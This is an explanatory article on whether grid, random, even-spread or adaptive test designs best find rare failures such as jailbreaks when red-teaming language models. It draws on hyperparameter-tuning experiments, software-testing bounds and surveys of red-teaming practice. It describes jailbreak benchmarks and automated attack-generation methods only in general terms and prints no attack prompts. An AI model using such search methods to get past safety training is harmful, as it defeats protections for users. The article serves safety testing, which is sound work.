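# Random search versus grid search for finding rare failures in AI red-teaming

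## Grid search, random search and rare failures: the terms of the question

AI red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system behave badly. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to respond to text from users, and the input is a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what this safety training should prevent. Red teams look for jailbreaks and other failures with a limited number of tests, because every prompt costs money and a person or another model has to judge the answer.

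Because of this limit, a team must choose between writing a prompt for every combination of attack style, topic and language and drawing prompts at random. Machine learning researchers have long faced the same choice when tuning a neural network, which means looking for good values of the settings that are fixed before training begins. Bergstra and Bengio (2012) argued in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that random trials beat a grid for that task. Whether their argument also holds for rare failures depends on how the failures are distributed among the possible inputs, and describing that requires some terms.

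### The terms, on one example

Suppose a team describes each prompt by three attributes: attack style (such as role-play), topic and language. Each attribute has ten possible values, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. The team can run 100 tests, so its budget, written n, is 100.

Grid search means testing every combination of a fixed set of values chosen for each variable. A grid of all thirty values would need 1,000 tests, so the team has to leave some values out. Five styles, five topics and four languages give 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 tests, but leave six languages untested. Random search means testing points drawn independently from a stated distribution, uniform unless otherwise noted. With a uniform distribution, each of the 1,000 combinations is equally likely at every draw. Any of the ten languages can come up, and the chance that a given language never does in 100 draws is about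 1 in 38,000. Chance determines which combinations are tested, and some may be tested twice.

Grid search and random search are both designs, which are rules for choosing all test points before the team sees any result. Another kind, the even-spread design, places points to avoid clumps and gaps. One example is the Sobol sequence, a computed list in which new points tend to fall into the gaps left by earlier ones. Another is the Latin hypercube, which cuts each variable's range into as many slices as there are tests and puts one point in each slice. For the team with 100 tests, the nearest equivalent to a Latin hypercube is to use each style, topic and language exactly ten times.

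A covering array is a small test set that contains every combination of values of any t variables at least once. For t = 2, the budget of 100 is just enough. The tests can be laid out in a ten-by-ten square, with a style for each row, a topic for each column and one of ten languages in each cell. Each cell is one test. If no language repeats within a row or column, every pair of values from two different attributes occurs exactly once. In adaptive search, the team uses earlier results to decide what to test next. If a role-play prompt in Welsh gets a partial answer, the next ten prompts may all be variations on it.

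The failure region is the set of inputs on which the system fails, and the failure rate, written v, is the share of the input distribution that lies in that region. If the model fails on every prompt in Welsh, the region contains 100 of the 1,000 combinations, and v is 0.1. A relevant coordinate is an input variable whose value affects whether a failure occurs, and in this example language is the only one. An outcome has low effective dimensionality when it depends almost wholly on a few of many variables.

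Now suppose the model fails only when a prompt is in Welsh, concerns chemistry and uses role-play. This is an interaction, an effect that appears only when several variables take particular values together. Only one combination fails, so v drops to 0.001. A problem can have both interactions and low effective dimensionality. For example, only three of fifty attributes may matter, and only in combination. The hit probability is the chance that at least one of the n tests falls in the failure region. It depends on the design, the budget, and the region's size and shape.

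Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt may produce nine refusals and then an answer. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. When it is low, a team can test a prompt that can trigger the behaviour and still not see it. Repeating the prompt makes the behaviour more likely to appear, but uses up more of the testing budget. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for gender bias in which Microsoft's red team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times.

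### How red teams choose prompts now

AI red-teaming has no standard method. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. Some manual exercises lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks, while automated ones stopped after a fixed number of queries or when the search converged.

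When people red-team with open instructions, their attempts cluster around familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, as Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) note in *STAR*, a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind. The result is far from a uniform random sample. Their remedy combines elements of grid and random search. Each participant received an instruction with up to five parameters: a rule to break, a level of adversariality, a use case, a topic the participant chose and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group the researchers picked at random. The resulting 8,360 dialogues were spread fairly evenly over the groups. The most common themes were gender stereotypes and racial bias, which many of the instructions had asked for.

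Tables are common in red-teaming work from 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) start with 264 plainly worded harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and transform them with known types of jailbreak. They treat hazard and attack as separate dimensions, and they keep the pairings of attacks and requests secret so that developers can't train against the test.

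*AutoRedClaw* and *CART*, two automated methods for language models and agents, start with a table and then use results to choose further tests. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) crosses nine risk categories with twelve attack strategies, making 108 pairings, and counts the samples in each so that the generator can turn to neglected ones. *CART* (2026) uses a matrix of risks and model capabilities, and covers each category once before adaptive selection begins. A team may want to direct testing towards neglected cells or towards successful attacks, which are different aims.

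The companies that build the models combine several approaches. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm a product could do and working back to the attacks that might cause it, with automated tools to widen coverage. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that human experts and outside testers looked for gaps, and that an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, took over 700,000 GPU hours. For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI retested known jailbreaks and ran new automated rounds. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports on a standard set of tests organized by the areas of its usage policy. Plain uniform sampling over a whole table is hard to find among these methods. Randomness mostly enters through a single attribute or through a language model that writes the prompts.

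### The nine-trial picture

Bergstra and Bengio illustrate the case for random search with a square whose two sides stand for two settings of a neural network, x and y. Performance is f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), and since h hardly varies, performance depends almost entirely on x. A three-by-three grid takes nine trials but tries only three values of x, because the three trials in each column share the same x. Nine random points try nine different values. The waste grows quickly with the number of settings. A grid with three values for each of five settings takes 3⁵ = 243 trials, and if only one setting matters, it still tries just three values of that setting. A researcher who knew the important setting beforehand could build a better grid, but in the neural network experiments it changed from one data set to the next. Random search doesn't require this knowledge, because its points cover the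 important settings as well as if the researcher had searched only those.

The formula adds a contribution from each setting that doesn't depend on the other setting's value, so the picture shows low effective dimensionality without interaction.

### From good settings to rare failures

The goal of tuning is to find a good setting, and there can be many. On the easiest of their data sets, Bergstra and Bengio estimated that the best-performing region took up a quarter or an eighth of the search space. A slightly worse setting still gives a usable network. A red team is looking for any prompt that makes the model fail, but there may be very few of them, and a prompt that nearly works counts as a refusal.

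Failures vary widely in how rare they are. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), which gave unsafe answers to 18.65% of jailbreak prompts and to 11.08% of the same requests when undisguised. At rates like these, almost any sensible design soon finds failures. Anthropic, by contrast, had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. The choice of design matters most when failures are so rare that a team may use its whole budget without finding one. Tuning always produces a best trial, but a search for failures can find nothing, and the team then has to decide whether the model is safe or the search looked in the wrong places. As Feffer and colleagues argue, finding few harms in some area is evidence about the red team's instructions as well as about the model.

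Tuning also has named variables, most of them numerical. In the 2012 experiments, the learning rate, which sets the size of the step taken in each round of training, ranged from 0.001 to 10, and the number of hidden units ranged from 18 to 1,024. Learning rates are continuous, and nearby values often behave similarly.

A prompt is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of twenty tokens. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, and 20 of them saw the work as exploring a space of possible prompts. One described it as "all combinations of the possible text". Most of the 22 were academics, and people inside large companies may see it differently.

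Researchers have not agreed on coordinates for this space. *STAR* used rules, use cases and demographic groups, *AutoRedClaw* uses attack strategies, and *CART* uses the abilities that a prompt exercises. All three include some category of harm but otherwise have little in common. Their attributes are labels that a team assigns to the strings, and every cell of the table still contains endless wordings, some of which may work while others fail. The labels also have no intermediate values. If the list has ten languages, random search can try at most ten, and a grid that includes all ten already covers them all. The count of nine against three therefore does not apply to such a table without adjustment.

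Random search needs a distribution to draw from, which is harder to choose for prompts than for a learning rate. A learning rate can reasonably be drawn uniformly on a suitable scale, but drawing tokens uniformly produces gibberish. Someone therefore has to decide what a typical prompt is, often by telling a language model what to write, and that decision affects how many failures the search finds.

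Feffer and colleagues measured how an attacking model's instructions affect its success rate. They rewrote five real instruction texts for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and had the same attacking model write and refine 100 prompts from each of the 45 versions. Against five target models, the attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of target model, at 1.31. The result for worked examples is weaker evidence, because only some of the five texts included them and something else in those texts could explain the gap. Still, a failure rate v clearly describes a model together with a distribution of prompts, so it is incomplete when quoted for the model alone.

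The last difference is in what a test returns. A trained network has an accuracy, say 76%, so researchers can rank the trials even when all of them are poor. A failure test often returns only yes or no, which gives them no way to rank a hundred refusals. The evaluator used by Maple and colleagues scores each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again on whether it gives usable help, but its final output is only "violating" or "not violating".

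Feffer and colleagues used a finer score, with a model grading answers on a ten-point scale and six or more counting as a success. Some of the methods in their review feed a numeric score back into the attack. Adaptive search can use this feedback, but a grid or random design fixes its points in advance, so a graded score can only help interpret the results.

Even a simple verdict that an answer is a failure can be wrong. The evaluator in the MLCommons benchmark passed 16.4% of the violating answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as violating. If one prompt in a thousand produced a real failure, a judge with that false-alarm rate would flag about 379 safe answers for every real failure in the sample, and the team would have to check them all to find it.

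## The neural network experiments of Bergstra and Bengio

Tuning a neural network avoids most of these difficulties, because every trial returns an accuracy and the variables already have names. The 2012 experiments therefore tested random search under favourable conditions. Bergstra and Bengio compared their random trials with grid searches they had published in 2007 with Hugo Larochelle and other colleagues. Those grids averaged 100 trials per data set.

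The eight data sets consist of small grey images, 28 by 28 pixels. Five contain handwritten digits: plain, rotated, over random pixels, over patches of photographs, and both rotated and over photographs. In two others, the network has to tell whether a rectangle is tall or wide. One of these uses bare outlines, and the other has photographs inside and behind the rectangle. In the last, the network has to tell whether a white shape is convex, meaning that it has no dents or gaps. For each digit set, the network learned from 10,000 images. Another 2,000 validation images served to compare settings, and 50,000 test images served to measure the accuracy of the network with the best settings.

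Bergstra and Bengio varied seven settings: the number of hidden units (the network's internal computing elements), the activation function each unit applies to its input, the method and the scale for choosing the starting weights, a penalty on large weights, the learning rate, and when the learning rate begins to fall. They drew values at random over roughly the same ranges as the 2007 grids and trained 256 networks per data set. Only 71 of the 256 count in the direct comparison with the grids, because the rest were trained on transformed images, which the grids had not used.

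### Eight trials against a hundred

Random trials are independent, so a batch of 256 can be treated as 64 experiments of four trials or 32 of eight. For each experiment size, Bergstra and Bengio took the best network from every experiment and plotted the spread of these networks' test accuracies. They call this plot a random experiment efficiency curve.

At size one, the plot includes every network, good or bad. As the experiments grow, the lower end of the spread climbs steeply, because a bad trial is rarely the best of its group. The upper end sinks a little because of how the experiments are scored. When several networks nearly tie on the validation images, Bergstra and Bengio average their test scores, weighted by each network's chance of being the true best, so a single lucky test score counts for less. Once the spread is narrow, further trials improve the result little. Later researchers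 can also check their own results against the curve. On the photo-filled rectangles, the best networks reached about 76%, and someone whose first four random trials all score below 70% should probably look for a fault outside the settings.

With seven settings, random searches of eight trials matched or beat the grids of 100. The evidence is limited, because 71 trials yield only eight complete groups of eight per data set, and the grid results are published figures rather than fresh runs with the same code. Still, small differences in procedure are unlikely to fully explain how random search did as well or better with less than a twelfth of the trials. A grid over seven settings is also very coarse. Testing every combination of just two values per setting takes 2⁷ = 128 trials, so a grid of 100 has to hold at least one setting fixed.

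Bergstra and Bengio then brought back the trials with transformed images. This added two settings, the kind of transformation and the amount of variation to keep in the images. Many of the new combinations made the networks worse, and random search now needed 32 trials to beat the old grids consistently. With 64 or more, it found better networks than it had in the smaller space. A grid would have needed more additional trials for the same extension, since trying just four levels of the second new setting would have raised the average to 500 trials. However, the old grids did not include the transformations, so this comparison does not separate the benefit of random search from that of the larger space.

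The curves also indicate the size of the good region. On the plain digits, groups of four or eight trials often included a network as good as the best of much larger groups, so Bergstra and Bengio estimated that the best-performing region fills a quarter or an eighth of the space. If a quarter of all settings are that good, four random draws include one of them on average and have a 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%, chance of including at least one. On the convex shapes and the rotated digits over photographs, results still varied considerably after 16 or 32 trials, which suggests much smaller good regions.

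Bergstra and Bengio note that the estimate holds only if the search has not missed a tiny region of much better settings. A search of 71 random trials has a 93% chance of missing a region that fills a thousandth of the space. Missing it hardly matters in tuning, but a red team may be looking for exactly that kind of region.

### Measuring which settings matter

To find out why so few trials were enough, Bergstra and Bengio fitted a Gaussian process to the results for each data set. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the result at an untried point from the results at similar points. In this case, what counted as similar depended on a length scale, written l, for each setting. They rescaled every setting to run from 0 to 1, and measured the similarity of two values a and b as

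exp(−((a − b)/l)²).

They then multiplied the similarities for all seven settings together.

When two networks differ only in their learning rates, by half the range, their similarity is 0.94 if l is 2, and the model predicts nearly the same accuracy for both. If l is 0.2, the similarity is only 0.002, and the accuracy of one network is almost useless for predicting that of the other. A short length scale therefore indicates that a setting matters, so Bergstra and Bengio used 1/l as their measure of relevance. They searched for the length scales that made the observed accuracies most probable. Because this search can give different answers, they ran it 50 times per data set, each time with a random 80% of the trials and new starting values.

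A few settings mattered most on every data set, and Bergstra and Bengio put the effective dimension between 1 and 4. The learning rate was always important, but the other important settings varied by data set. For the photo-filled rectangles, it also mattered when the learning rate began to fall; for the convex shapes and rotated digits, the weight penalty mattered; and for the outlined rectangles, the number of hidden units did.

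Data sets with one or two relevant settings were also the easiest to tune, and two random trials were often enough to tune them reasonably well. Those with three or four relevant settings consistently required at least eight trials. This pattern fits the explanation, but it covers only seven data sets. The eighth, rotated digits over photographs, was among the hardest to tune, and Bergstra and Bengio place it in neither group. They also give no threshold for counting a setting as relevant, so the range of 1 to 4 is partly a matter of judgement.

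*Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) later measured relevance with functional ANOVA, a method that divides the variation in error among single settings, pairs and larger groups. (A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training.) The learning rate was again the most important single setting on average. But single settings and pairs explained little of the variation, because a few combinations of several settings produced extremely high errors. This is a reason for caution in applying the 2012 argument to failures, since the settings that most affect how well a network performs may not be the ones that make it fail.

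Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, used random search to measure how error varies with hyperparameters. They trained 1,024 small language models, 1,024 text classifiers and 1,024 image classifiers. Near the best settings, error rises along a smooth curve in every direction that affects it. If one ignores the noise between repeated runs, the share of random trials within a distance e of the best possible error is proportional to e^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Halving the remaining distance takes twice as many trials when γ is 2 and eight times as many when γ is 6. This structure held for 34% to 57% of the random trials, depending on the task. When each trial gives only a yes-or-no result, there is no such slope towards the target.

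### Why the relevant settings must be unknown

The finding that different hyperparameters matter on different data sets is as important to the argument as the low effective dimension. If only the learning rate matters, and its good values form a band covering one eighth of its range, a researcher who knows this can fix everything else and try eight evenly spaced learning rates, one of which is certain to be good. This one-variable grid is better than random search, which has a probability of 1 − (7/8)⁸, or 66%, of succeeding in eight trials.

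If the researcher is wrong and the weight penalty is what matters, the chance of success drops to one in eight, because all eight trials share a single value of the penalty. Random search still has a 66% chance, whichever setting matters. It gives up some efficiency to protect against a wrong guess.

In the 2012 experiments, a researcher could have guessed that the learning rate would matter, but not which other settings would. Bergstra and Bengio calculate that a grid with four values for each of four settings would take 256 trials, and might still leave out a setting that matters for the next data set. A team that has tuned similar networks or attacked similar language models many times may know enough about which settings matter that it doesn't need random search to guard against this risk.

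### Thirty-two settings and an expert

The hardest test in the 2012 paper used deep belief networks, an older kind of network whose layers are first trained one at a time without labels. A three-layer network has 32 settings, eight for the whole network and eight for each layer. Two values for each setting would give over four billion combinations, and a single trial can take hours. In 2007, Larochelle and colleagues had therefore combined small grids with their own judgement. They would try a few learning rates, refine the values based on the trend, and then consider making the layers larger. This took an average of 41 trials per data set, with 13 on one and 102 on another.

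Bergstra and Bengio ran 128 random trials per data set. The best network from these trials was worse than the experts' three-layer network on three data sets, equally good on four and better on one. It was worse on the three sets of digits with random pixels or photographs behind them, and better on the convex shapes.

Random search had about three times as many trials as the experts, which makes its losses more serious. But the trial count understates the experts' effort, because they applied what they had learned on one data set to the next. Bergstra and Bengio's scoring method also slightly underestimates the performance of their own networks. Neither point changes the overall picture. Even experiments of 64 or more random trials gave quite variable results, a sign that the best regions were small and that random draws did not reliably find them. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*,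 a companion paper from 2011, Bergstra and other colleagues called random search "unreliable" for these networks and got significantly better results on the most difficult data sets with two methods that choose each trial based on the previous ones.

Bergstra and Bengio explain the experts' success in the same way. The experts used small grids at each step, which are inefficient, but they gained more by learning from the results than they lost by using grids.

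### Five assumptions

The argument for random search over grid search, as these experiments support it, relies on five assumptions.

1. Only a few coordinates are relevant. Irrelevant settings cost random search nothing, but each relevant one makes the target harder to hit. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, give an example in which a trial succeeds only if every relevant setting falls in the right half of its range. With three relevant settings, random search needs 23 trials for a 95% chance of success. By the same formula, it needs more than 3,000 with ten.

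2. Relevance is aligned with the search variables. A grid wastes trials because its points share values along its own axes. If performance depended on 3x + y instead of x alone, the nine points of a three-by-three grid would give nine different, evenly spaced values of that sum, and nothing would go to waste. Bergstra and Bengio make the same point about the simulated targets in their paper: had the targets been turned at an angle to the axes, a grid could have come close to random search.

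3. Nobody knows in advance which coordinates are relevant. Someone who does know can space the trials evenly along those coordinates and do better than chance.

4. The good region is not tiny. A few dozen trials are enough only when good settings fill a fair share of the space, as they did for the plain digits.

5. Earlier results play no part in the choice of later trials. The neural network experiments compare two fixed designs, and winning that comparison says nothing about adaptive search, which did better on several of the deep belief networks.

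The first three conditions concern the advantage of random search over a grid. If one of them does not hold, random search may do no worse than before, but a well-chosen grid may match or beat it. If the good region is tiny, both methods are likely to fail, so the choice between them matters less.

### Random search in tuning today

Researchers who study tuning have largely accepted the argument. Franceschi and colleagues describe a growing consensus that random search should be the baseline method. The reasoning also appears in textbooks in other fields, such as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026).

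Random search is also popular because it is convenient. A researcher can stop at any time, add trials when more computers become free, or lose a trial to a crash. The completed trials are still a valid random search, whereas removing points from a grid leaves holes in it.

Researchers' practice in their own projects is more mixed. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) lists how the original researchers chose settings for 20 published models. They ran an explicit grid, random or Bayesian search for seven, tuned three in some other way on validation data, and used fixed settings for ten. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, suggest that many potential users doubt whether advanced methods are worth the time and find them hard to understand or configure.

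Random search is probably not the best fixed design either. Franceschi and colleagues cite 2017 experiments in which designs that spread points evenly consistently beat it on a series of deep learning tasks, though they know of no theoretical result that explains this. One weakness of random search is that its points can cluster by chance. If a square is cut into quarters, four random points land in four different quarters only 3 times in 32, whereas a two-by-two grid always covers all four.

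Adaptive methods often do better than random search. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tuned 14 settings of a small language model and gave each method three 24-hour runs. They scored the results in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting settings scored about 0.991. Random search reached 0.9873 on average, and an adaptive method called TPE reached 0.9768, almost four times the improvement. TPE fits one distribution to the settings that have scored well and another to the rest, then picks settings that are much more likely under the first.

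The methods differed mainly in how they dealt with failed trials. Random search ran out of memory in 56% of its trials, compared with 11% for TPE, which learned to avoid the settings that caused these failures. Random search still outperformed several methods in which a language model proposed the settings.

When there are very few trials, how well random search compares with other methods depends on the scoring. Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, gave language-model agents and conventional methods five attempts at each of 30 tuning tasks. On their scale, 0 means no improvement on the starting settings and 1 means reaching the reference result. Random search averaged −0.03, while the best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.41. However, only the fifth attempt counted, whereas in ordinary tuning a researcher would keep the best of the five. This puts random search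 at a disadvantage because its last draw is no more likely to be good than its first.

Grids also still appear in recent research. *Revisiting Multi-Object Tracking Baselines* (2026) compares eight ways of tuning a program that follows several moving objects through a video. One of them tunes a single setting at a time, trying a small grid of values and keeping the best before moving on to the next setting. To save time, it runs some tests on only part of the video. It scored higher than random search and the other samplers that ran every trial in full, with roughly half the computation. Like the experts of 2007, this method uses small grids and builds on earlier results.

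## A small target hidden in a cube: what each design's chance of a hit depends on

In the neural network experiments, Bergstra and Bengio could only estimate the size of the good region from how quickly random trials succeeded. In a simulation in the same 2012 paper, they set the size themselves. The target is a box that fills 1% of a cube with sides of length 1, and a trial succeeds if its point falls inside the box. As in many tests for failures, a near miss counts the same as any other miss.

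### A target of one per cent

Bergstra and Bengio used cubes and elongated boxes as targets, each in three and five dimensions. They drew the side lengths of the elongated boxes at random and rescaled them to give a volume of 1%, which made many boxes much longer along some axes than others. When a box runs nearly the whole length of an axis, the variable on that axis hardly affects whether a trial succeeds. The elongated boxes therefore have low effective dimensionality, unlike the cubes.

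Bergstra and Bengio placed 100 targets at random and counted how many each design hit, for every budget from 1 to 512 trials. The same budget can produce many different grids. Sixteen trials in five dimensions could mean sixteen levels on one axis and a single level on the others, or two levels on each of four axes and a single level on the fifth. They tried all such divisions, apart from those that only reorder the axes. Random search needed no simulation because each trial misses with probability 0.99, so n trials hit at least once with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 trials and 95% for 300.

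On the elongated boxes, every grid did worse than the other designs. On the cubes, most grids again did worst, but a few did best. Latin hypercubes did no better than random search. The Sobol sequence was consistently ahead by a few percentage points, most clearly between 100 and 300 trials. That lead is small for a test on 100 targets, where the sampling error is about five points at a budget of 100 trials. The test also used the same targets for every budget, so the consistency of the lead is less convincing than it looks.

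Grids do badly on elongated boxes because both the boxes and the rows of grid points run parallel to the axes. A thin box that contains one grid point usually contains several, and the extra hits don't help a team looking for its first failure. This disadvantage shrinks or disappears when the targets lie at an angle to the axes.

A few grids probably did well on the cube-shaped targets partly because Bergstra and Bengio kept every target wholly inside the unit cube. In five dimensions, a target with 1% of the volume has sides 0.398 long, so on each axis it must start between 0 and 0.602. Any such interval contains the point one third or two thirds of the way along the axis. A grid with just those two levels per axis has 2⁵ = 32 points and hits every such target, whereas 32 random draws have a 27.5% chance of hitting any given one.

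The grid has this advantage because the targets are more likely to cover the middle of each axis than the ends. If a target that runs off one edge instead continues from the opposite edge, every position is equally likely to be covered. The same 32 points then hit only 21% of the targets, fewer than 32 random draws would. Wrapping the edges suits red-teaming better because many of a red team's variables, such as a list of ten languages, have no middle.

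### Grid and random search, calculated

Suppose an input has d coordinates, each running from 0 to 1, and the system fails only when k of them each fall in a particular interval of length a. The other d − k coordinates are irrelevant. The failure rate is then v = a^k. Random search hits the failure region unless all n tests miss it, so its hit probability is

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

This formula depends only on the budget and the failure rate, so the number of coordinates and how many of them matter make no difference as long as v stays the same.

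A grid with m levels on each axis uses n = m^d tests. To keep the result from depending on a lucky position, shift the whole grid by a random amount along each axis, and let points that leave at one end re-enter at the other. On a relevant axis, neighbouring levels are 1/m apart. If a is smaller than 1/m, the interval contains at most one level, and it contains one with probability ma. The shifts on different axes are independent, and a grid includes every combination of its levels, so it hits whenever each of the k intervals contains a level. Its hit probability is

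(ma)^k.

When nv is small, random search hits with a probability of about nv, which equals m^d × a^k. This is m^(d−k) times the grid's probability. Each irrelevant coordinate therefore multiplies random search's relative chance of a hit by m, and the two designs have about the same chance when every coordinate matters.

Take six coordinates with three levels each, which makes 729 tests, and a failure rate of 0.0001.

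| Relevant coordinates (k) | Interval length (a) | Grid's hit probability | Random search's hit probability | Grid points in the region when the grid hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.03% | 7.0% | 243 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.09% | 7.0% | 81 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.27% | 7.0% | 27 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.81% | 7.0% | 9 |
| 5 | 0.158 | 2.4% | 7.0% | 3 |
| 6 | 0.215 | 7.3% | 7.0% | 1 |

In every row, both designs average 729 × 0.0001, or about 0.073, failing tests per run. With two relevant coordinates, the grid finds failures in only one run out of 1,111, but it finds 81 of them in that run. Random search usually finds failures one at a time, so with the same average, many more of its runs find at least one.

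A team that knew which two coordinates mattered could use its 729 tests as a 27-by-27 grid over those two. Its hit probability would be (27 × 0.01)², or 7.3%. This is 81 times the probability for the grid over all six coordinates, but barely above the 7.0% for a team that draws at random without knowing which coordinates matter. In the earlier learning-rate example, where the good region filled an eighth of the space, the same kind of knowledge raised the chance of success from 66% to 100%. For a rare failure, knowing which variables matter helps a fixed design very little unless the team also knows something about which of their values matter.

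The formulas also apply to a table of prompt attributes. If an attribute has ten values and one of them is necessary for a failure, then a is 0.1, and choosing the grid's values at random from the list replaces the random shift. In the earlier example of ten styles, ten topics and ten languages, a grid of 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 tests covers five styles, five topics and four languages. If the model fails on every Welsh prompt, the grid has a 40% chance of finding the failure, because it covers four of the ten languages. A hundred random draws are almost certain to find it. If the failure needs Welsh, chemistry and role-play together, the grid's chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%, and that of random search is 9.5%.

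### A ceiling for every design

No design can exceed the 7.3% hit probability in the last row of the table. If the target is placed at random with wrapped edges, so that every position is equally likely, each of a design's n test points has probability v of lying inside it, wherever the other points are. The expected number of points inside the target is therefore nv. A hit means that at least one point is inside, so the hit probability cannot exceed nv. A design reaches this limit only if the target can never contain two of its points at once, because a second point inside the target counts toward the expected number without making a hit more likely.

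The proof does not depend on the target's shape, its angle to the axes, or the number of relevant coordinates. It also holds for a target split into separate pieces with total volume v.

Random search comes close to this ceiling. Its hit probability is at least 1 − e^(−nv), where e is about 2.718. The gap is widest at nv = 1, where a perfect design is certain to hit and random search has a 63% chance, so the perfect design is 1.58 times as likely to hit. The ten-by-ten covering array for styles, topics and languages is one such design for a failure that needs one particular pair of values. At nv = 0.073, the value in the table, the best possible design is less than 4% more likely to hit than random search, and at nv = 0.01 it is half a per cent more likely.

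Adaptive search has the same ceiling on its chance of a hit if each test returns only pass or fail. Every result before the first failure is a pass, so the team could list in advance the tests the method would choose up to that point. Until the first hit, the method is therefore a fixed design. It can do better only if the results give more information, such as a score that rises near a failure, or if the team has some reason to expect failures in one place rather than another.

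A similar limit in software testing applies to the average number of tests needed to find the first failure. Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, considered testers who know the size, shape and orientation of the failure region but not its location. According to the summary in *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009), no strategy can bring that average below half of what random testing needs when tests are drawn with replacement. The proof treats every location as equally likely, and the best strategy is a regular grid, run in any order. Testers need to know the region's size and shape to space that grid to fit it, and a red team working blind doesn't know either.

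The factor of two also follows from the upper limit of nv on the chance of a hit. After n tests, the chance that a search has not yet found a failure is at least 1 − nv. Summing 1 − nv over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches zero gives the smallest possible average number of tests needed to find a failure, (1/v + 1)/2. Random testing needs 1/v on average. For a failure rate of 0.0001, that is 10,000 tests for random testing and at least 5,000.5 for any other design.

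If one combination in a table of 1,000 fails, random draws with replacement take 1,000 tests on average to find it, while going through the table in any order without repeats takes 500.5. The difference comes entirely from not testing the same combination twice. When the number of tests is small compared with the table, random draws seldom repeat, so avoiding repeats helps little.

The number of tests before the first failure also varies widely around these averages. Merkel's 2005 thesis, *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing*, which already contained the limit of one half, points out that this number follows a geometric distribution, so its standard deviation is about as large as its mean. A researcher has to repeat a random search about 400 times to measure its average to within 5%. A red team that finds its first jailbreak after 3,000 prompts with one method and 9,000 with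 another has therefore learned almost nothing about which method is better.

When failures are very rare, the ceiling of nv keeps the chance of a hit low for every design. If one prompt in a million fails and a team can run 10,000 tests, nv is 0.01, so no arrangement of the tests raises the chance of a hit above 1%. To do better, the team has to run more tests or find a distribution of prompts in which failures are more common.

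### What even spreading adds

Even-spread designs are attempts to reach the ceiling without knowing the target's shape. *Critical Hyper-Parameters*, a 2017 Google Brain paper by Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues, compares designs by the distance from a target point to the nearest test. When all d coordinates matter, this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/d) for grids, random search, and the Halton and Hammersley sequences, which are computed lists of points like Sobol's. When only k coordinates matter, it shrinks as 1/n^(1/k) for random search and the two sequences, but still as 1/n^(1/d) for a grid. With 729 tests and six coordinates, two of which matter, the distance is 1/27 for random search and the sequences and 1/3 for a grid, ignoring constant factors.

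Like random search, the sequences are no less effective when some variables are irrelevant. They also guarantee that no gap exceeds a certain size, which random draws can't. In experiments with language models and image classifiers, Bousquet and colleagues found suitable settings in far fewer runs with such sequences than with random search.

With the same number of tests, a perfectly spread design is at most 1.58 times as likely to get a hit as random search, but it can reach a high chance of a hit with far fewer tests. For a 95% chance, random search needs about 3/v tests, while a perfectly spread design needs 0.95/v, less than a third as many. For a 5% chance, they need 0.051/v and 0.05/v. Even spreading therefore saves many tests for people who tune neural networks, who usually work near the high end of this range, but almost none for a team searching for a very rare failure, which works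 near the low end.

A calculation in *Fully Parallel Hyperparameter Search* (Cauwet, Couprie and colleagues, 2019) explains the result for Latin hypercubes in the 2012 simulation. In two or more dimensions, the chance that a Latin hypercube misses a small cube in one corner of the space approaches e^(−nv) as n grows and nv stays fixed, the same limit as for random search. A Latin hypercube always hits a failure that depends on one variable and covers at least one whole slice of that variable's range. But it pairs the slices of different variables at random, so it hits a failure that depends on two variables together only by chance.

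Cauwet and colleagues proved more generally that Latin hypercubes and jittered sampling (drawing one random point from each cell of a grid) improve on random search only by a constant factor, even when only some variables matter.

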